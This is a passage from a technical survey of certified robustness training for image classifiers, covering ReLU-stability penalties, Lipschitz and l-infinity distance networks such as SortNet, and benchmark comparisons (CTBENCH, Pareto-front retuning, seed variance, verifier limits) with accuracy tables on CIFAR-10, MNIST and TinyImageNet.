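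The envelope penalty matches the certified accuracy of the Wong–Kolter bound, and its standard accuracy is 12.6 points higher. The last row uses loose, IBP-like linear bounds; tighter CROWN-style bounds gave nearly the same certified accuracy, 51.57%. On MNIST, the envelope method certified slightly more images than CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 but fewer at 0.3 and 0.4, trailing by at least 1.5 points at 0.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall at larger radii to the rougher loss landscape of linear bounds, which Lee and colleagues also measured.

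### Keeping ReLUs stable

A penalty can also target the verifier's running time. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add for each ReLU with input interval $[l,u]$ the term

$$-\tanh(1+l\,u).$$

The product $lu$ is negative if the unit is unstable and positive if it is always active or always inactive. In the worked network, each unit contributes −0.35 around (0, 0), where the interval is [−0.8, 0.8], and −0.88 around (1, 0), where it is [0.2, 1.8]. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so making a stable unit more stable gains little. Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparse, which by itself let an exact solver handle some verification problems that had been intractable. Making units stable then sped up verification by a factor of 4 to 13.

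Because the boundary bends only where units switch, this penalty pushes possible bends out of the boxes around the examples. This does not have to reduce accuracy. The three-unit network from an earlier section has no unstable unit in any of the four boxes, and its boundary still encloses (0, 0) from above and below. The penalties in COLT and IBP-R have the same purpose but use a different function of $l$ and $u$.

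### Margin divided by slope

Both kinds of penalty need bounds that hold in a particular box. A *Lipschitz constant* is a single number for the whole input space. The logits have constant $L$ if moving every input coordinate by at most $r$ can change no logit by more than $Lr$. In the worst case, the correct logit falls by $Lr$ and a rival rises by $Lr$, so the prediction is safe for every

$$r \;<\; \frac{\text{margin}}{2L},$$

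where the margin is the smallest one on the original image. Suppose the two highest logits are 0.30 and 0.25 and $L=1$. The certified radius is then 0.025, or 6.4/255, enough for ε = 2/255 but not for 8/255, which needs a margin above 0.063. With $L=10$ the radius would be only 0.64/255.

If we know a constant for the margin itself, the radius is the margin divided by that constant, without the factor of 2. In the worked network, the slopes of $m$ are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on which units are active, and zero if neither is. In each case the absolute slopes add up to at most 2, so the constant is 2. All four examples have a margin of 1, so each has a certified radius of 0.5. This is the exact distance to the boundary, and twice the radius certified with IBP at (1, 0) and (0, 0).

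It is hard to prove that the constant is 2. A fast method multiplies one number per layer, the largest row sum of absolute weights. Here that gives 2 × 2 = 4 and a radius of 0.25 at every point, which matches IBP at two points and is worse at the other two. In a deep network, the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) therefore develops tighter bounds on the constant that can still be used in gradient descent. Its training method raises the logit margin and lowers the constant in the directions in which an example is vulnerable. This pushes the boundary away from the example. A larger margin alone could come merely from scaling the outputs, which doesn't move the boundary. The experiments cover changes of limited Euclidean length, not the ε-box.

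### Neurons with a built-in limit

The other way to obtain a reliable constant is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network's constant can't exceed 1 either. With ordinary neurons, the absolute weights in each row must then sum to at most 1, which is a severe restriction. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, show this limitation with logical functions such as "or", which is true if at least one of its $d$ inputs is 1.

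Suppose a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, has to be below a threshold when all inputs are 0 and above it when any one input alone is 1. Switching on input $i$ alone changes the sum by $w_i$, and the smallest absolute weight is at most $1/d$. For the input with that weight, one of the two points therefore has a certified radius of at most $1/(2d)$, which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers or changing the activation function does not help, as long as the activation treats each neuron separately. The function $\max_i x_i$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, but it separates the same points with a radius of 1/2. Real images need not contain such a logical rule, though digit images come close to the theorem's setting because their pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

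The theorem does not apply to *MaxMin* networks, which take the larger and the smaller of two values. However, finding the maximum of 784 inputs by comparing pairs takes ten rounds, and the MaxMin networks in earlier work had at most four layers. The MaxMin network that Zhang and colleagues list for MNIST certifies 79.0% of images at ε = 0.1 and 2.0% at ε = 0.3.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaced the weighted sum altogether. Each neuron computes the largest coordinate difference between its input and a stored vector,

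$$u(x)=\lVert x-w\rVert_\infty+b=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b .$$

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$. By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by at most $r$ in every coordinate changes this output by at most $r$, whatever $w$ and $b$ are. An *ℓ∞-distance network* consists entirely of such neurons, so its logits have Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Certification needs no relaxation because there are no intermediate ranges to bound. The verifier computes the logits in one ordinary forward pass, and the certified radius is half the gap between the two highest.

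For the four examples of the worked network, four hidden neurons are enough, each storing one example and outputting the distance to it. The second layer can then make each class's logit equal to minus the distance to the nearest example of that class. At (1, 0), the class-A logit is 0 and the class-B logit is −1, which gives a radius of 0.5. The radius is also 0.5 at (0, 0), and it is 1 at (0, 2) and (0, −2).

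*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per image can certify all of any dataset at radius $r$ if images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart. According to measurements the paper cites, $r$ is 0.106 for CIFAR-10, or 27/255, more than three times the larger benchmark radius. The same construction certifies the three points from an earlier section on which interval bounds fail, at every radius below 1. However, such a network may still misclassify new images, as may the nearest-image rule it implements.

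### From distance networks to SortNet

Training these networks is hard. The maximum in each neuron depends on a single coordinate, so almost all of its weights receive no gradient. The standard remedy is to train with

$$\lVert x-w\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i|x_i-w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which every coordinate influences, and to raise $p$ from 8 to 1,000. But a layer of this kind with $d$ inputs has a constant of $d^{1/p}$. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at $p=8$, the product over the layers is about 568, so a margin that looks comfortable early in training proves almost nothing.

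Earlier training used a hinge loss that penalised any margin below 80/255, five times the margin needed for certification at 8/255. Only 1.62% of the training images reached that threshold. For the rest, the loss is linear in the margin, so training merely raised the average margin, regardless of ε. Zhang and colleagues instead start with cross-entropy, which works at any scale, and phase it out as $p$ grows. This leaves a capped hinge loss, under which misclassified images no longer affect the weights. On the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

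*SortNet*, from the 2022 work, generalises the neuron. It shifts its inputs, applies an activation function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

$$u(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\big[\sigma(x+b)\big]_{(i)},\qquad w_i=(1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}.$$

The subscript $(i)$ marks the $i$-th largest value. Each sorted value has Lipschitz constant 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so the neuron's Lipschitz constant is also at most 1. When ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, and the neuron reduces to the distance neuron.

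Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, but training can avoid it by dropping each value at random with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. For the values 5, 3 and 1 with ρ = 0.5, the maximum is 5 half of the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 1 an eighth of the time. The average is 3.375, which equals the weighted sum of the sorted values. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training images took 14 seconds, and certifying the whole test set took eight.

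### Why the ranking reverses with the radius

On CIFAR-10, SortNet is the best method at one radius but far behind at the other. The table gives standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The IBP and AD-CERT results come from the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

| Network | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance, new loss | 60.61% / 54.12% | 54.30% / 40.06% |
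| SortNet | 65.96% / 56.67% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| SortNet with ReLU head | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.13% / 39.99% |
| ReLU, IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| ReLU, AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

That comparison lists the better SortNet variant at each radius. The 56.94% at 2/255 comes from the version with a small ReLU network on top, which does need interval bounds for its last layers.

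At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is lower than AD-CERT's because its standard accuracy is 13 points lower. Loose certificates can't explain the gap, since SortNet's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack is 57.03% and even a perfect verifier would add less than half a point to its certified accuracy. SortNet also certifies 86% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 82% for AD-CERT.

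The limit on the slope does not force this loss either. For any classifier, we can define the logit of each class as the signed distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. These logits have Lipschitz constant 1, and half the margin is at least the true distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. Every robust classifier therefore has a version with the same decision boundaries and exact Lipschitz certificates at all radii, so the loss must come from the particular networks or their training.

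The architecture is a plausible cause. SortNet's layers are fully connected, while the ReLU networks are convolutional, which gives them a built-in advantage on images. Zhang and colleagues list better architectures for images as future work in both papers. Replacing distance neurons with SortNet's richer ones added 2.6 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but only 0.3 at 8/255. This offers some support, since the type of neuron evidently matters more at the smaller radius. But no experiment here compares a convolutional version with a fully connected one.

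Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance networks face more optimisation and generalisation problems when ε is very small. A new loss alone improved these networks by 6.8 points at ε = 8/255 and 3.2 points at ε = 2/255, so training clearly limits them. But the gain was smaller at the smaller radius, so this evidence doesn't tie the optimisation problem to small radii in particular.

SortNet now trails the best ReLU networks at 2/255 and leads them at 8/255, and the best-supported explanation is that ReLU networks have improved mainly at the smaller radius. SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than that of plain IBP by one point at 2/255 and five points at 8/255. Since IBP, newer losses have raised the certified accuracy of ReLU networks by nine points at 2/255 but only about half a point at 8/255. These losses rely on branch and bound, which can contribute much less at the larger radius.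 SortNet gains nothing from a stronger verifier at either radius.

The advantage at large radii may also be specific to CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SortNet certifies 93.40%, slightly less than IBP's 93.80%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it reaches 18.18%, compared with 19.82% for IBP and 28.19% for AD-CERT.

### Lipschitz networks for Euclidean distance

Much of the work on Lipschitz networks limits the Euclidean length of the change to the input instead of its largest coordinate. The certified radius is then the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, so a margin of 0.2 with $L=1$ gives about 36/255, a common benchmark radius. This radius isn't comparable with an ε of similar size, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change of length about $55\varepsilon$. A Euclidean certificate for 36/255 therefore guarantees an ε-box of only about 0.65/255.

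The restriction on ordinary layers is also milder here. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve Euclidean length exactly, so a signal can pass through many layers without shrinking. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, combine a new layer of this kind with a loss that limits how far training pushes any one margin. In a network with a fixed constant, scaling up the outputs can't enlarge all margins at once, so enlarging one example's margin may come at the expense of another's. Their *logit annealing* loss is

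$$-T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\,\ln p_y ,$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class, computed after subtracting a fixed offset from its logit and dividing all logits by $T$.

The factor $(1-p_y)^\beta$ weakens the gradient as the margin grows. With two classes and β = 2, the gradient with respect to the margin is 60% of cross-entropy's at $p_y=0.5$ and 3% at $p_y=0.9$. Training then concentrates on examples whose margins are still small, which, according to the paper, raises the margins of most examples. Logit annealing reduces the gradient gradually, whereas the envelope penalty and the hinge loss for distance networks stop at a fixed distance or margin.

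## How much has certified accuracy improved?

At small radii, the best ReLU networks now have twelve to thirteen percentage points more certified accuracy than the IBP networks that Shi and colleagues trained in 2021. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the difference is less than one point. COLT had already beaten IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by then, with 60.7%, so the best result there has risen by only about four points. Part of the gain over IBP comes from better losses, and the rest comes from better settings and stronger verifiers.

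The table gives standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. Kaulen and colleagues report a range of networks for each method, and their rows show only the network with the highest certified accuracy.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Shi and colleagues | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.92% / 17.87% |
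| IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% / 60.94% | 49.73% / 34.78% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | Müller and colleagues | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |
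| SABR | *CTBENCH* | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.90% / 64.49% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TAPS | original paper | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 28.34% / 20.82% |
| TAPS | *CTBENCH* | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | original paper | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |
| STAPS | *CTBENCH* | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
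| MTL-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |
| MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.10% / 64.61% | 51.87% / 35.74% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

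### What *CTBENCH* equalised

Researchers in certified training usually copied competing methods' results from earlier papers, because rerunning the methods took too much computation. Those results came from different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues put six certified-training methods into one library and trained them all with the same type of network, initialisation and random seed. They then verified every network with IBP, followed by CROWN-IBP and the branch-and-bound program MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

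Mao and colleagues also corrected an error in the existing training code. Some of it changed the batch normalisation statistics more than once per training step, so the ordinary loss and the robust loss applied to slightly different networks. *CTBENCH* sets the statistics once per batch, so any method can mix the two losses. Published settings also tended to overfit, so they adjusted a penalty on large weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

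These changes helped the old baseline, IBP, most where it had been far behind. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose by 3.1 points, and MTL-IBP's lead over it shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. On TinyImageNet, the lead shrank only from 8.2 to 7.9 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points in the original papers to 0.15 points after retuning.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the corrected code. In one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with 93.10% in the original paper. Tuning the settings raised this to 93.80%, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. The code seemed to matter more on a smaller five-layer network, where MTL-IBP certified 92.49% with *CTBENCH* and 91.45% with De Palma and colleagues' code, and IBP certified 92.88% and 81.81%. But part of these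 differences may come from the settings, since those that suit one code base may not suit another. Mao and colleagues think the effects of code and settings cannot be cleanly separated, because correcting the code also let researchers use settings that they could not use before.

*CTBENCH* chose settings for certified accuracy and treated standard accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, as secondary. Its MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has 1.2 points higher certified accuracy than the original network but 1.3 points lower standard accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which settings are better overall.

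### From single networks to Pareto fronts

Kaulen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing *Pareto fronts*. A method's front consists of the trained networks that no other network beats on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. Along the front, higher standard accuracy therefore comes with lower certified accuracy.

To find these networks, they ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, split into three searches of 100. Each trial trains a complete network with one combination of settings. The first ten combinations in a search are random. After that, two statistical models predict the standard and certified accuracy of untried combinations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then picks the combination with the largest expected gain in *hypervolume*, the area of all accuracy pairs that at least one network found so far matches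 or exceeds. A network with 80% standard and 60% certified accuracy covers an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second network with 70% and 65% would add 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. One with 75% and 55% would add nothing, because the first network is better on both measures.

Running a complete verifier in every trial would have taken too long, so the searches counted only the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. They also ignored extreme networks, such as those below 60% standard or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues then picked one network from each group of nearly identical ones on the resulting front and ran α,β-CROWN on it for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

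At 8/255, the count made without branch and bound is a good substitute for the final certified accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 or higher for every method. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP, so the search may have missed networks that only branch and bound can certify.

The next table gives the other end of each front, the network with the highest standard accuracy.

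| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 62.20% / 28.33% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 61.43% / 28.72% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 59.12% / 28.68% | 42.27% / 23.13% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 58.82% / 32.55% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all four methods. SABR leads where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP leads where certified accuracy is high. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 0.12 points (twelve images) on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on TinyImageNet.

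Comparing single networks had given a different result. In *CTBENCH*, the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has higher standard and certified accuracy than the SABR network. But the retuned SABR front includes a network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than those of the MTL-IBP network in the table above.

At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP from 2018, contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, but the differences are modest throughout. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a retuned IBP network certifies 94.00% of the 10,000 images, two images more than AD-CERT.

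Retuning also weakens the case for distillation. On TinyImageNet, the retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures, although AD-CERT had looked clearly better than *CTBENCH*'s SABR network. At 2/255, CC-Dist and the retuned SABR network with 81.96% standard accuracy each lead on one measure, by less than half a point. The distillation methods may also have room to improve, because nobody has searched their settings as thoroughly.

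### Which settings were undertuned?

To check that their gains didn't come from their own code, Kaulen and colleagues first retrained published configurations in it and got similar results. For example, IBP with Shi and colleagues' settings reached 53.21% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with the published 52.85%. The gains must therefore come mainly from new settings.

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting explains. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, one of the most important settings was κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. Recent work had mostly set κ to zero. *CTBENCH* allowed values up to 0.3, and its best IBP networks on all three datasets used zero. The three IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for TinyImageNet ended training with κ between about 0.87 and 0.93, so the ordinary loss kept most of the weight until the end. Both standard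 and certified accuracy rose.

Retuning improved CROWN-IBP even more. At 2/255, its standard accuracy rose from the 71.52% reported in earlier literature to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 60.94%. The method's second weight, β, sets how much the loss relies on CROWN-IBP bounds rather than plain IBP bounds. At 2/255, the listed networks ended training with β between 0.87 and 1, so they used the tighter bounds almost exclusively. At 8/255, β ended between 0 and 0.06, so training had switched almost entirely to IBP. An automatic search thus reproduced the pattern behind the paradox of certified training, in which tight bounds help at small radii but hurt at large ones.

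The setting that balances the attack against the bound mattered most for SABR and MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, *CTBENCH* had used a SABR box of 0.4 times the full radius. The search yielded 0.001 or 0.002 times the training radius, with attacks on a larger box. SABR's certified accuracy rose by eight points and its standard accuracy by ten. This agrees with De Palma and colleagues, who found that carefully tuned SABR performs about as well as their own losses on that dataset.

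Settings other than the balance, α, also matter. Kaulen and colleagues ran a second search for MTL-IBP that tried 20 values of α and kept De Palma and colleagues' other settings. Judged by CROWN certificates, the full search matched the α-only front at 8/255 and partly beat it at 2/255. The full search's 2/255 networks had four or five epochs of ordinary training before the radius began to rise, whereas earlier work had used at most one.

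A wider search might improve even these fronts, because several of the best settings were at the edge of the search range. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's α and SABR's smallest boxes were at the lower limit of 0.001. At 8/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy used the largest box allowed, half the radius, while *CTBENCH*'s used 0.7 times the radius. This may explain why the search reached only 34.96% certified accuracy, compared with *CTBENCH*'s 35.34%.

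### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test images and then report that accuracy. The standard error of a 64% accuracy measured on 10,000 images is about half a percentage point, so picking the best of several hundred networks favours those that happen to do well on these images.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set for their main results so that others could compare them, then measured the effect of doing so on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20% of the training images, repeated the tuning to maximise accuracy on those images, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set were better everywhere at 2/255, for all four methods, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. Some of the gap could also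 arise because setting images aside may leave fewer for training.

This inflation affects every method in the main table, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on large differences between methods. It matters most for leads of half a point or less.

### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks if their random seeds differ. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this changes certified accuracy. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, varying only the seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

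At ε = 0.007, the networks certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Their standard accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a dataset of Mars images with and without frost, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε. Le and Cao compared these figures with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and they conclude that such results are likely unconvincing.

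Their networks had ordinary training, though, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to certified training. The choice of ε also exaggerates the variation. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the average certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.6% to 22.3%. When accuracy falls this steeply, a network that resists slightly larger changes than another will have far more certificates.

Mao and colleagues provide a better guide for certified training. They used three seeds per method, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy.

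| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| SABR | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

The variation is far too small to explain the eight-point gap between IBP and the newer methods at 2/255, but it is large enough to make the order of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP uncertain there. At 8/255, it is large enough to account for the differences between all five methods. The older papers' results are also biased upward, since those papers reported the best of three seeds.

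Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search, so lucky runs had a better chance of reaching the front. When they retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some turned out to be worse than others on both measures. They therefore treat differences from earlier results as significant only if they exceed half a point. By that standard, AD-CERT's lead of 0.47 points over the retuned MTL-IBP network at 2/255 is not significant.

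### Verification as a bottleneck

Better verifiers can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network. The next table shows how much the newer methods depend on better verifiers, using the certified accuracy of *CTBENCH*'s CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers. Each verifier's figure includes the images already certified by the verifiers that need less computation.

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Under attack |
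|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

When CROWN-IBP is the verifier instead of branch and bound, the six methods rank in almost exactly the reverse order. MTL-IBP comes last with CROWN-IBP, so a researcher without a complete verifier would have rejected it.

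The choice of branch-and-bound program matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the program that De Palma and colleagues used, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two programs disagreed on only 15 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255.

Today's best programs still leave many images undecided. Of the 60 hard VNN-COMP 2026 problems described earlier, α,β-CROWN left 22 undecided. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition rules cap a benchmark's combined time limits at six hours, an average of six minutes for each of 60 problems. But even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the test images for one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. That network's true robust accuracy could therefore be up to 14.3 points higher than its certified accuracy, which is more than AD-CERT's lead over the 2021 IBP network at this radius.

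Verification can also take longer than training. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the 300 training trials took Kaulen and colleagues 237 hours, and verifying the networks from the front took about 1,311 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the verification time to 208 hours. Certified accuracies fell slightly, but almost the same networks remained on the front. For TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of allowing more and more time to certify a few extra images.

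### Gains from the method, the settings and the verifier

The main table gives a rough split of the gains between training method and tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 11.8 points from Shi and colleagues' IBP network to the retuned MTL-IBP network. The share due to tuning depends on which change is made first. Retuning IBP first adds 3.1 points, and switching to MTL-IBP then adds 8.6. Switching methods first adds 10.4 points, and retuning then adds 1.4.

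| Data and ε | Total gain | Change of method | Retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.8 points | 8.6 to 10.4 | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.8 points | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 12.8 points | 8.2 to 8.9 | 4.0 to 4.6 |

"Retuning" here also includes differences in code and verifiers. On *CTBENCH*'s IBP network for 2/255, branch and bound certifies 1.8 points more than interval bounds do. If the original IBP figure came from interval bounds alone, more than half of IBP's 3.1-point gain could be due to the verifier.

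The gain from the method could still be an illusion if newer losses only produced networks that suit branch and bound better. The attack results rule this out at small radii. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so *CTBENCH*'s figures limit how much it can have changed between IBP and MTL-IBP:

| Data and ε | IBP, true robust accuracy | MTL-IBP, true robust accuracy | Change |
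|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% to 56.10% | 64.41% to 67.69% | +8.3 to +11.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% to 35.48% | 35.41% to 36.02% | −0.1 to +0.7 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% to 19.84% | 27.73% to 28.49% | +7.9 to +8.7 points |

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is truly robust on at least 8.3 percentage points more of the test images, regardless of which verifier is used. Its decision boundary must therefore be better placed, and the strong verifier makes it possible to prove this improvement. The same is true on TinyImageNet.

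At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could raise the MTL-IBP network's lead over IBP to at most 0.7 points. All six *CTBENCH* networks fail to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images at this radius, compared with about 766 if their failures were independent. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder than others, and that training could start with the easier ones.
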